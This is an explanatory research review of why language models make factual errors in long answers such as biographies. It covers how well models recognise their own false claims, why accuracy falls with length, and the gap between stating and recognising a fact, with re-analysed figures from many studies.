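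Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and then justified the answer, so a wrong answer came with a specific false claim, such as a supposed factor of a prime number. The researchers asked the same model, in a new conversation, whether that claim was true.

GPT-4, for instance, named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. When asked separately where Hale had studied, it rejected Pennsylvania and correctly named Bowdoin College. But it also wrote, incorrectly, that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth, and it confirmed this claim when asked.

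| Question set | Errors ChatGPT recognised | Errors GPT-4 recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 396 of 410 (97%) | 417 of 442 (94%) |
| Prime numbers | 125 of 339 (37%) | 346 of 374 (93%) |
| Senators | 98 of 153 (64%) | 323 of 435 (74%) |

In the published averages, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its errors and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The paper prints ChatGPT's figure for the senator questions as 68.6%, but the counts give 64.1%, which lowers its average to 66%. Only the senator questions test facts stored during training, because checking a factor takes arithmetic and the flights were in the prompt. The senator questions are therefore the closest to a biography, and both models recognised well over half of their errors on them.

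Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the models to check true claims, so nobody can add a Self-Known score to these figures. A model that answered "No" to every checking question would be counted as recognising all its errors.

The questions also pushed the models into committing to an answer too early. When the prompt added "Let's think step by step", both models answered all 500 senator questions correctly. Even the 112 false claims that GPT-4 had endorsed disappeared, which suggests that many of them were slips too. However, the right answer was always "No", so a prompt that only made the models more willing to say "No" would have had the same effect. Zhang and colleagues expect snowballing in open-ended writing too, but they didn't test it.

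### How many errors are slips?

To count a model's errors on facts it knows, researchers must first establish what it knows. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were. They then asked the questions about known facts again with a different prompt, and counted any wrong answer as an error despite knowledge.

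Such errors turned up on 4% to 24% of the known questions. The rates were highest when the prompt began with three wrongly answered questions, but even a request for accuracy could cause errors. Llama 3.1 8B normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any issues in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, depending on the model and prompt, but at most 3.2% of the errors made from ignorance. The two groups therefore seem to differ in kind.

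A year later, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested the same three models with prompts that resemble ordinary requests. The models now got 4% to 11% of the known questions wrong. From the published numbers, we can also calculate what share of all errors were on known questions. On one set of trivia questions, Llama knew 66.0% of the answers but got 5.2% of those wrong, which is 3.4% of all questions. It never answered another 30.6% correctly. Errors on known questions therefore made up about 10% of its errors. Across the three models and two question sets, the share is between 4% and 10%. This calculation leaves out the few questions with mixed results and assumes that the models would still fail the questions they had failed six times.

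So at least nine in ten errors by these small models came from missing or false knowledge. By contrast, the larger models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded nearly all the facts in the test by Calderon and colleagues, so at least four fifths of the facts they failed to recall without extended reasoning must have been encoded. With extended reasoning, models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

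Model size and the definition of knowledge each explain some of this difference. Simhi and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model gives six correct answers out of six, while Calderon and colleagues also count facts that the model recalls only with the help of a Wikipedia passage. The six-answer test would probably class such a fact as unknown. Whether an error counts as a guess or a slip therefore depends partly on how much help the model gets in recalling the fact.

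Models also get many facts right only some of the time. Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, collected 150 answers to each of 200 prompts about events in 2020 and 2022 from ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. They discarded answers with uncertain labels and prompts whose answers were too consistently right or wrong, and still kept 77% of the 300,000 answers. So for many prompts, the same model gave both right and wrong answers. Ricco and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has the fact but retrieves it unreliably. But luck could explain some of the right answers. A model that guesses at random among ten plausible winners of a tournament will be right about 15 times in 150.

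### Rare people and topics

ChatGPT's biographies in 2023 were far less accurate for obscure people than for famous ones, and models in 2026 still have this problem. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models encode rare facts almost as often as popular ones, with a gap of a few percentage points, but that the gap in recall is often more than 25 points. These models therefore still make many more errors on rare facts, mainly because they fail to recall facts they have encoded.

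If errors about rare facts are often slips, a model should be able to reject many of them. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) comes close to testing this on long answers. A model writes an answer, splits it into claims and turns each claim into up to three questions. It answers those questions without seeing the original text, then estimates what percentage of the new answers contradict the claim or anything written before it. The table gives the average estimate for two sets of prompts, one mostly about lesser-known people and one about popular topics.

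| Model | Lesser-known people | Popular topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 18% | 4% |
| Qwen2 | 30% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 | 30% | 8% |
| Mistral | 32% | 9% |

All five models contradict themselves more often about lesser-known people, where they also make more mistakes. Contradiction also varies more from claim to claim within those biographies, so the models seem to combine facts they can repeat with details made up to fit the story, rather than being equally inconsistent on true and false claims. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and writes a whole life story to match. Several versions of the biography agree with one another, but the model gives inconsistent answers when asked only about the profession.

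These figures combine true and false claims, so they don't give a Self-Known or a Self-Unknown score, and they can't be used to calculate whether the two scores sum to more than 100%. They do set a rough upper limit on the Self-Unknown score. If a fifth of GPT-4o's claims about lesser-known people are false, and the 7% is the share of claims it would reject, then it would reject only about 37% of its errors even if every rejected claim were false. Its Self-Unknown score could exceed 50% only if fewer than about 15% of its claims were false. Mistral could reach that score with far more errors, because it contradicts itself more than four times as often.

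### Errors made with high certainty

A check works best if the model was in doubt when it made the error. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model knows the right answer but gives a wrong one with high certainty. They tested versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma with three measures of certainty: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers mean the same thing. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

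Between 10% and 40% of the errors made despite knowledge were above the threshold. But the prompts were somewhat odd. One imitated a child with a school project, and another told a story about two students and contained deliberate typos. *HACK* repeated the test with 56 more natural prompts and got almost the same range, 9% to 43%.

Some of these errors also recur when the prompt changes. Simhi and colleagues compared the questions on which a model made high-certainty errors under different prompts. On one question set, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap (shared questions divided by all questions in either group) was 26–41%, compared with 5–14% for errors drawn at random. An error that recurs across several rewordings could well recur when the model is asked a checking question. They also compared several ways of catching these errors. Prompting methods, including one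 that asked the model to reflect on its own answer, caught the fewest.

Larger size and further training didn't lower the certainty of errors. Errors from the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had a certainty equal to or slightly higher than those from the 9-billion version. In Mistral's base version, about 20% of errors had a certainty of at least 0.5. After training to follow instructions, about 20% had a certainty of at least 0.9.

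For small models, high-certainty slips make up at most about 4% of all errors, assuming that slips are at most 10% of errors and that at most 43% of slips are highly certain. Confident guesses and false beliefs could be a much larger group. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* excludes cases where the model is certain of a wrong answer because of a false belief.

### False beliefs

If a model learned a common misconception from its training text, it will probably repeat the misconception when asked to check it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared five small models' performance on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one of difficult science questions and one designed to elicit popular misconceptions. The models chose an answer and then gave the probability that it was correct.

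For Qwen-7B, this probability had an AUC of 0.886 on the science questions but only 0.667 on the misconceptions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B was at chance on the misconceptions, with 0.494. TinyLlama scored 0.363, so the probability tended to be higher for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

Misconceptions may not explain all of this. DeepSeek's self-check was also weak on the science questions, and rewording the checking prompt raised Qwen-1.5B's AUC on misconceptions from 0.548 to 0.620. But the drop for Qwen-7B, the best self-checker of the five, is large.

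*HalluLens* does not count false answers as hallucinations if they agree with the training data. Excluding them makes the remaining errors concentrate more strongly on claims the model can't confirm, because it removes some of the errors that models endorse most firmly. A reader who wants to know whether a biography is true has no reason to exclude false answers of this kind. They are probably less common in biographies of obscure people, since a model can learn a falsehood only if it appears in the training text.

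### Does the gap behind a claim also produce its endorsement?

If a model writes a false claim because it lacks the fact, it will still lack the fact when asked to check the claim. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations arise in pretraining wherever a model can't distinguish false statements from true ones. If so, self-checking would be least reliable on the claims most likely to be false.

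*Verification Mirage* measures this effect most clearly, though for questions about medical images. Six models checked their own answers in a new conversation and accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones, a Self-Unknown score of 29%. Overall, 48.5% of their verdicts were wrong. If half of the answers were wrong, the Self-Known and Self-Unknown scores would sum to about 103%, and if 40% were wrong, to less than 100%. Random verdicts would give a sum of 100%, so the checks were close to useless.

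Models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, depending on the model, so a model that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, since the model repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it in 79.0% of cases.

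Written facts are probably easier to check than medical images. In a side test, models accepted wrong answers to medical questions 22 to 34 percentage points more often than wrong answers to general ones. But models can be too confident about written facts too, even when they decline most questions. In *HalluLens*, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 83% of short questions drawn from Wikipedia, and 48% of the answers it did give were wrong.

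Still, a model that lacks a fact may not endorse its own guess. Suppose it has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. It has to write some date, but if asked whether that date is right, it should give a probability of about 0.3%. If it is choosing between two colleges, the one it writes will have a probability of at least 50%, and the model may well endorse it. Guesses with many possible answers, such as dates and page numbers, should therefore be easier to catch than guesses about nationality or profession. This holds only if the model uses the same probabilities when checking as when writing, and models that agree with nearly everything they see don't.

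### What wrong labels do to the scores

Some claims labelled unsupported are true, so the model is sometimes right to accept them. In the opening section's table of 100 claims, 40 were labelled unsupported, of which the model accepted 12 and rejected 28. If ten of those 40 are in fact true, the effect on the share of errors the model rejected depends on how many of the ten it had accepted.

| | Labels as given | Ten accepted "errors" are true | Ten rejected "errors" are true |
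|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Known score | 48/60 (80%) | 58/70 (83%) | 48/70 (69%) |
| Self-Unknown score | 28/40 (70%) | 28/30 (93%) | 18/30 (60%) |
| Sum | 150% | 176% | 129% |

The middle column is more likely if the model endorses mislabelled true claims as often as it endorses other true claims. In that case there is a simple rule. Let m be the share of claims labelled unsupported that are really true, k the Self-Known score, u the real Self-Unknown score and u′ the measured one. The measured score mixes real errors with true claims, so

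u′ = (1 − m)u + m(1 − k)

Adding k − 1 to both sides gives

k + u′ − 1 = (1 − m)(k + u − 1)

Wrong labels of this sort reduce the amount by which the two scores exceed 100%, but they can't create an excess or turn a real one into a shortfall.

The correction can be large. If m were 0.35 and the measured scores were the table's 80% and 70%, the real excess would be 77 percentage points instead of 50, and the real Self-Unknown score would be 97%.

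The rule may be too generous. A true claim is most likely to be mislabeled when evidence for it is hard to find, and a model is also likely to doubt such claims. The right-hand column of the table would then be closer to the truth. Comparing scores from different studies is risky for the same reason. Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of evidence source or judging model changed factuality scores more than any of the five training methods they tested.

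### How strong is the concentration?

Wrong labels can't explain the weakest results. The 2023 figures for ChatGPT's biographies, which people labelled by hand, imply a Self-Known score of about 94% and a Self-Unknown score of about 16%. Even if 10% of the claims labelled as errors were true, the Self-Unknown score would rise only to 17% under the rule above.

At the original scores, 1,000 claims from those biographies divide up as follows.

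| | Supported | Not supported | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT rejects | 35 | 67 | 66% |
| ChatGPT endorses | 548 | 350 | 39% |

The claims that ChatGPT rejects have about three times the odds of error of those it endorses, but 350 of the 417 errors (84%) are among the endorsed claims. Someone with time to check a tenth of the text would find about 67 errors by starting with the rejected claims, compared with 42 by choosing at random.

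GPT-4's 74% on the senator questions shows that a model can recognise most of its errors when they are slips of a particular kind. The model's judgement of its own claims is a poor guide to other errors, because it misses endorsed guesses by definition, is unreliable on false beliefs, and may miss slips made with high certainty. Finding those errors requires someone to check claims the model has confirmed.

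## Why does accuracy fall as an answer gets longer?

Models usually make more mistakes late in a biography than early in it, probably in part because they write down the facts they know best first. There are three main explanations for the decline:

- Error propagation: one false claim leads the model to write others that fit it, as in the snowballing experiments.
- Long context: the more text comes before a claim, the worse the model recalls the fact it needs.
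- Facts exhaustion: the model uses up its reliable facts and fills the remaining space with details it is less sure of.

The possible causes of falling accuracy have different implications for self-knowledge. If error propagation or long context is the cause, many late errors are slips, and the model should do better when asked about the claim alone. If the model has run out of reliable facts, late errors are mostly guesses, which it may or may not reject when asked about them separately.

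### Semantic drift and stopping early

In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) measured how cleanly the true claims in a biography come before the false ones, a pattern they call semantic drift. For every point where the text could be cut in two, they averaged the share of claims before the cut that were supported and the share after it that were unsupported. The biography's score is the highest of these averages. If 88% of the claims before the best cut are supported and 78% of those after it are unsupported, the score is 0.83.

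Biographies by Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 0.78 on average, and those by six other models averaged between 0.77 and 0.79. Because the score uses the best cut, many texts score above 0.5 even when their true and false claims are in random order, so these averages are weaker evidence than they seem. Spataru and colleagues compared the scores with those of shuffled claims and found a statistically significant order in just over 40% of Llama's biographies.

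They also tried ending each biography early. The simplest method stopped as soon as the end-of-text token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Another method generated several versions of the biography and stopped when the sentences became less consistent with the other versions. For comparison, they cut each biography at its best point, which is only possible once someone has labelled the claims.

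| Where the text stops | Claims per biography | Factual precision | True claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal length | 43.9 | 44.6% | 100% |
| End marker among the top five tokens | 14.5 | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Agreement with other versions drops | 13.4 | 67.6% | 46.3% |
| Best cut, using the labels | 10.0 | 81.7% | 41.8% |

Even the best cut removes 58% of the true claims. On average, about 34 claims come after it, and about 11 of them are true. So true claims become rarer, but Llama doesn't run out of them. The decline starts early, with the best cut falling within the first tenth of the claims in 37% of the biographies.

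Precision can also rise without much shortening. When Spataru and colleagues generated five versions of each sentence and kept the one most consistent with other samples, precision rose to 53.3% with 40.2 claims per biography. Having Llama query a second model with access to documents didn't help, largely because Llama couldn't handle that model's mistakes.

### Longer biographies from GPT-4o

The main test of the three explanations is a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths, from about 100 to 500 words, and changed nothing else in the prompt. Factual precision, as measured by their evaluator, BAFE, was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

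The added text is less accurate than these averages suggest, because a long biography also contains the easy facts from a short one. Suppose every 100 words contain the same number of claims, and the first 100 words of a long biography are as accurate as a 100-word biography. The second 100 words then have a precision of 89.9%, and the last 300 words 89.4%. The error rate nearly doubles after the first 100 words, from 5.5% to about 10%, and then barely changes.

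Precision by sentence shows a similar early drop. It was 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% across all sentences after the first. If GPT-4o is running out of its most reliable facts, it does so within a few sentences.

Accuracy falls by only four percentage points in total, which is less than BAFE's error rate, so some of the fall may come from the evaluator. Details that appear only in a 500-word biography are probably harder to find on Wikipedia or Google, so BAFE may reject more true claims in the longer texts.

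### Do early errors cause later ones?

In one test of error propagation, Zhao and colleagues marked each claim 1 if it was false and 0 if it was true, then calculated the autocorrelation, which measures whether errors tend to occur a given number of claims apart. It was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart.

If 10% of claims are false, an autocorrelation of 0.1 means that an error is about twice as likely after a false claim (19%) as after a true one (9%). But the effect disappears after one claim, and it may not be propagation. Neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence, and one wrong detail can make both false.

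This method compares each claim with the average for its own biography, so it would miss an early error that made the entire rest of the biography less accurate. To cover that case, the researchers ran the second test, in which they changed the facts in the first sentence, for example moving Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there.

| | Original opening | Altered opening |
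|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.79% | 91.17% |

Later sentences were slightly more accurate after the opening was altered to give a false birth date, perhaps because they contained fewer claims (58.6 on average instead of 60.4). But this is a mild test, since little else in a biography depends on the birth date. A wrong profession could cause more errors, as in the example from Fan and colleagues where a model wrote a whole life story to match one.

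Other experiments appear to show stronger propagation. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, gave 16 open models 600 prompts, each asking for five facts about one topic. After four correct answers in a row, the next was correct 57% of the time, compared with only 24% after three wrong ones. They interpret this as correct answers leading to more correct answers and errors leading to more errors.

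Differences between topics could produce the same numbers, since half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. Suppose a model gets 60% of the facts right on easy topics and 20% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and no answer influences another. After four correct answers in a row, the topic is almost always easy, so the next answer is correct about 60% of the time. After three wrong answers in a row, the next answer is correct about 24% of the time. These runs are therefore weak evidence that one error causes the next.

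*From Architecture to Output* (2026) reports an intervention whose result differs from that of the GPT-4o test. When three models answered questions about obscure facts, replacing the first error halved the number of errors that followed, and a false replacement worked as well as a true one. A false statement in the text therefore isn't enough to cause more errors. The additional errors seem to come from the model building on its own particular mistake, which inserting a birth date wouldn't reproduce.

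Errors can propagate strongly outside factual writing. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors they inserted into the earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reason before answering were not affected by the inserted errors. The histories contained up to a hundred turns with many errors, while GPT-4o saw one altered sentence, so a biography full of mistakes might still make a model's later claims less accurate.

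### Does the preceding text impair recall?

To test the effect of long context, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write two sections about each person. The first covered early life or personal life, and its requested length varied from 100 to 500 words. The second, titled "Career", was always about 200 words long, and they scored only this section.

The precision of the section that followed hardly changed when the first section was longer. It was 92.50% after an early-life section of about 100 words and 92.26% after one of about 400 words. When the first topic was personal life, it rose slightly, from 92.49% to 92.79%. The longer first sections almost certainly contained more errors, so the result is also evidence against error propagation.

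But 500 words is short for a current model. In the running-total task, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when every earlier total was correct. Accuracy also falls in summaries of long documents. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked four models for summaries up to 30% as long as the source and scored how well the source supported each claim. When Llama 3.1 8B summarized Wikipedia texts of 8,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last.

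The models were given the source text, so they could not have run out of remembered facts. Human-written summaries of news articles recovered toward the end while Llama's got worse, which suggests that Llama's decline wasn't caused by running out of important things to say. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model increasingly attends to its own summary instead of the source. Mistral 7B showed neither this shift in attention nor a consistent decline, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Facts exhaustion therefore can't be the only cause of late errors, at least in texts much longer than GPT-4o's biographies.

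### Does the model run out of reliable facts?

The direct test of facts exhaustion keeps answer length fixed and changes how many words the model must write about each topic. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 400 words about one part of a person's life, or for 200 words on each of two parts. They combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics in the same number of words.

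Answers that covered both early life and career had a precision of 88.27%, compared with 86.02% when each answer covered only one of the two. For early life and personal life, precision was 85.35% with both topics and 82.49% with one. Across the topic pairs, covering both topics raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For these two pairs, that is about a sixth fewer errors. All the answers were about equally long, so neither length nor distance from the prompt explains the gain. Going deeper into one topic seems to lower accuracy.

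It is less clear that missing knowledge is the cause. In the published example, the 400-word account of the actor Doug Sheehan's early life says that he "was exposed to the entertainment industry from a young age". Anyone asked for 400 words on the childhood of a little-known actor would be tempted to write something like it. BAFE would mark the line as an error if it found no support, although the line might be true. So a longer answer may use up the public evidence about a topic as well as the model's knowledge of it.

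Another published example looks more like a slip. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, which the researchers mark as wrong. Its 100-word biography said he took office in February 2010. Because the model gave a different date in the shorter biography, it had probably not run out of knowledge about the event.

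Accuracy may also fall for a simpler reason, which is that people and models both put the easiest facts first. A biography opens with nationality and profession, which are easy to remember and to guess. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tried to control the content by asking for five specific facts, and accuracy still fell from 51.3% for the first to 30.1% for the fifth. However, a language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles and may have started with the basics. Comparing accuracy at each position with accuracy on the same questions asked separately would show how much of the fall comes from harder questions.

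### Are late claims more often self-unknown?

If later claims come from less certain knowledge, a model should reject more of them when asked whether they are true. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this. They measured whether the claims were true, and inferred from the pattern of errors that GPT-4o was less sure of the later ones.

The results from Tu and colleagues seem to contradict the inference, since several models' Self-Known and Self-Unknown scores stayed nearly flat while unsupported claims increased. But each score covers only true claims or only false ones. The share of all claims that the model rejects also depends on how many are false:

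share rejected = p(1 − k) + (1 − p)u

where p is factual precision, k the Self-Known score and u the Self-Unknown score. If both scores stay the same and precision falls by one percentage point, the share rejected rises by k + u − 1 points. With scores of 80% and 70%, that is half a point. Late claims can therefore be self-unknown more often even if both scores are perfectly flat.

Facts exhaustion should also change the scores a little, because some true claims late in an answer are lucky guesses. Suppose a model firmly knows some of the facts it claims and guesses the rest. The claims it knows are all true, and it endorses 90% of them. 40% of its guesses are true, and it endorses 40% of all its guesses, with true and false ones equally likely to be endorsed.

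| | Start of the answer | End of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Firmly known claims | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Guesses | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Factual precision | 94% | 88% |
| Self-Known score | 88% | 85% |
| Self-Unknown score | 60% | 60% |
| Claims rejected | 15% | 20% |

The numbers of guesses and errors both double, yet one score falls by three points and the other doesn't change. A fall of that size would be hard to detect with 100 biographies per model and imperfect labels, so flat scores are compatible with facts exhaustion.

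These results are also compatible with late errors being slips, as long as the model recognises slips about as often as it recognises guesses. Tu and colleagues lean toward this explanation and suggest that error propagation causes the slips. The GPT-4o experiments count against propagation, but they used a different model. Late errors could also be plausible filler, which a model may endorse as readily at the end of an answer as at the start.

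*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) comes closest to testing the prediction. It divided the claims in answers from open models into five equal groups by position and asked each model to assess its own claims. Average confidence fell from the start of the answer to the end, whether the model judged a claim alone, judged it with context, or rated its confidence from 0 to 10. But confidence based on how often a claim recurred in new answers was lowest in the middle, perhaps because most answers share stock openings and closings.

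Facts exhaustion predicts falling confidence, but slips would also produce it if the model rejects them when asked. The two explanations differ in what they predict for true claims. A model that has run low on reliable facts should be less sure of its late true claims than of its early ones, while a model that only slips more often should be equally sure of both. The only evidence of this kind comes from ChatGPT, which withdrew its endorsement from more late true claims than early ones when Tu and colleagues added "None of the above" as a third option. This favors facts exhaustion, but the evidence is weak because the third option is odd.

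### Newer models and reasoning

Zhao and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, partly because their experiments need a model that keeps to a requested length. Not all tests on other models find that accuracy declines. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in errors toward the end of answers, and its error detectors worked as well on late claims as on early ones. It grouped answers into those with up to 6 claims, 7 to 12 claims, and more than 12 claims. The last group had too few answers to support firm conclusions, and GPT-4o's biographies were much longer still, at about 60 claims.

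Stories by newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, don't clearly get worse with length either. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that the number of contradictions in them rose roughly in proportion to length, as it would if every page had the same chance of containing one.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were less accurate on long answers than similar models without reasoning. QwQ-32B had a precision of 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen-2.5-32B. QwQ-32B also gave more detail, which could explain its lower precision. But DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate than DeepSeek-V3 even though it gave less detail, so length can't explain both results.

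More reasoning has no consistent effect on accuracy. *HalluHard* (2026) found that stronger reasoning tended to make answers longer and more detailed without reliably lowering the hallucination rate. In *PhantomBench* (2026), reasoning models hallucinated more than other models, yet the open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low. *HalluHard* also found that errors carry over from one reply to the next, which can't be observed in a single biography. In tasks that required citations, 3–20% of the incorrect references from a model's first reply appeared again later in the conversation.

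## Why do stating a fact and recognising it come apart?

A model can reject a claim it has just written, even though its parameters haven't changed. One reason is that recognising a fact takes less training than stating it. A model that has read a fact only a few times can often confirm it when someone proposes it, but write something else when it has to state the fact itself. Recognising the correct fact helps the model catch its errors only if it also rejects the wrong version, and models sometimes accept both.

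### One fact asked two ways

Asking a model "What is the capital of France?" tests whether it can state a fact, while asking "Is Paris the capital of France?" tests whether it can recognise the fact. Researchers call the difference in performance the generation-verification gap. A model can fail at recognition by rejecting Paris or by accepting London, so Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give the model one true and one false proposal for each fact and average the results. The false proposal has to be plausible, because "The capital of France is Banana" is too easy to reject.

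Recognising a fact is easier than stating it, partly because the model only has to choose between "True" and "False". To state a name, it has to pick the right token from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more, often several times in a row. If a name has four tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 80%, it writes the whole name only about 41% of the time.

But it is also easier to be right by luck. A coin toss gets half of all true-or-false questions right and almost no open ones. Suppose a model can state a share g of the facts, recognises exactly those, and guesses on the rest. Its verification accuracy v is then

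v = g + (1 − g)/2 = (1 + g)/2

If a model can state 40% of the facts and guesses true or false on the rest, it gets about 70% of the verdicts right, because half of its guesses are correct on average. The 30-point difference requires no extra knowledge. If g is the share of facts a model can state, only a verification accuracy above (1 + g)/2 shows that it recognises facts it can't state.

### Teaching models invented facts

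Nobody knows how often a commercial model has read a given fact, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten statements about each fact, with no questions, and trained eight open models on them. The models were a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. After every pass through the training text, they asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure.

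All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. For part of the training, they verified facts with accuracy well above chance but could state almost none of them, so lucky guesses can't explain the gap. The gap usually closed with more training, and sooner in the larger models, but the smaller Phi-4 still had one at the end. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed, so a falling loss didn't indicate whether there was a gap.

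The models may have recognised the facts through familiarity alone. To check that they could also reject false claims, the researchers asked whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. But a model can accept the true claim and reject this one based on which two names have appeared together, even if it couldn't produce either name. Choosing between two invented drugs for the same disease would be harder, and closer to spotting a wrong college in a biography.

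Forgetting also affects stating a fact more than recognising it. When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, the ability to state the invented facts collapsed. Recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point, especially in larger models and in those that had been trained on the facts for longer. So a model may recognise a fact it can't state because it never fully learned it, or because it has partly forgotten it. The invented facts were short, clear sentences taught to models that had already been trained, so the gap between stating and recognising may be larger or smaller for facts that a model learns from ordinary text during its first stage of training.

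### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models. They chose three kinds of facts that get different amounts of coverage: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. The facts dated from 2002 to 2024, and more recent events generally have more text about them online. False proposals were close to the truth, changing a price by up to 2%, a score by up to ten points, or two of the five lottery numbers.

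GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 went through three stages as coverage increased. With very little text about a fact, they could neither state nor recognise it. With more, they could recognise it but often not state it. With plenty, they could do both. Share prices reached the third stage earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it for any year.

The researchers didn't test long answers, but each regime suggests what should happen in one.

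| Coverage in the training text | What the model can do | Expected in a long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Very little | Neither state nor recognise the fact | Many errors, with verdicts close to random |
| Moderate | Recognise the fact, but often not state it | Many errors, of which the model can reject a good share |
| Plenty | State and recognise the fact | Few errors |

A biography can contain all three kinds of fact. If an actor's school has moderate coverage and the date of the actor's stage debut has almost none, the model should catch errors about the school more easily than errors about the date. The Self-Unknown score of the whole text then depends on how many errors of each kind it contains.

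For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was in the middle regime. It stated the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Its verification accuracy was therefore 84%, clearly above the 75% expected if it judged correctly when it could state the score and guessed otherwise. If one person proposes the right score and another a wrong one, the model will accept only the right one about 70% of the time, assuming its two verdicts are independent.

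The gap is much harder to see in the averages over all years and all three kinds of fact. The last column below gives (1 + g)/2, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Facts stated | Verification accuracy | Expected if it guesses on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
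| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

Every model except Nano is within two points of chance. Nano has the largest published gap, 39 points, but its verdicts were less accurate than guessing. Davidson and colleagues subtract the chance level in their definition of verification, but not in these averages. The averages could still hide a real gap in the middle regime if the models also reject some facts they can state. But the averages don't support the broader idea that strong models generally recognise much more than they can state.

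In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) could check directly whether a model had read about a subject, because they used OLMo 2, an open model with public training text. The model answered multiple-choice questions and then judged its own answers. The researchers conclude that it judges itself reliably on material from its training text and at about chance level on later events. But the figures for the largest version, with 32 billion parameters, suggest that its high score on familiar material comes mostly from having few errors to find. On academic questions from the training text, 83.8% of its verdicts were right, but approving every answer would have scored 83.0%, the share it had answered correctly. On the two sets of later events, 53% to 55% of its verdicts were right, and rejecting every answer would have scored 56%.

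### Accepting the truth and rejecting an error

A model can be good at accepting true claims without being good at rejecting false ones. Davidson and colleagues showed this by changing the answers to their invented facts and training models further on the new version. The models then stated the new answer and stopped giving the old one, but when asked, they confirmed both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. It makes sense, since the training text presented the new answer as right but never presented the old one as wrong.

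Real text has the same problem, since an article about someone's new job rarely says that older articles are now out of date. In the song charts, where positions change weekly, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 rejected another song from the same top ten more easily than one that had held the position a week earlier or later. A model that gives a person's former job as current in a biography may therefore confirm it when asked.

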